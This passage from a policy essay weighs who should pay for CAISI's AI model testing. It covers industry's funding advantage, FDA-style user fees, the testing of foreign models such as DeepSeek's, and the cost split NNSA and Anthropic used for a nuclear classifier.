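Companies create the risks that CAISI tests for and earn money from the models. They also have the computing power and many of the best researchers. CNAS estimates that American firms invested $109 billion in AI in 2024, and CAISI's budget is roughly 0.01% of that. The Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". By that reasoning, taxpayers should not pay for product checks that the maker can afford.

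The argument has the same limits as the criterion OSTP proposed for federal research in 2025. Companies will pay to make their own products reliable but have little reason to pay for shared tests that might embarrass them.

The argument is weakest for CAISI's work on foreign models. No American company has a duty to pay for tests of DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek is unlikely to pay the American government to publish their weaknesses.

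Fees could move some of the cost to developers while leaving the government in charge of the tests. Drug companies already pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. But a drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine, whereas AI developers take part in CAISI's testing voluntarily, at least in law. A large fee could lead some of them to decline. It could also make CAISI dependent on the companies it tests. Congress would need to set the fee in law so that no company could bargain over it.

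NNSA and Anthropic divided the work on their nuclear classifier more practically, with the agency supplying expertise and the company paying to build and run it. Developers that already give CAISI special versions of their models could reasonably provide computing time as well, but CAISI would still need public money for its staff, private benchmarks and work on foreign models.
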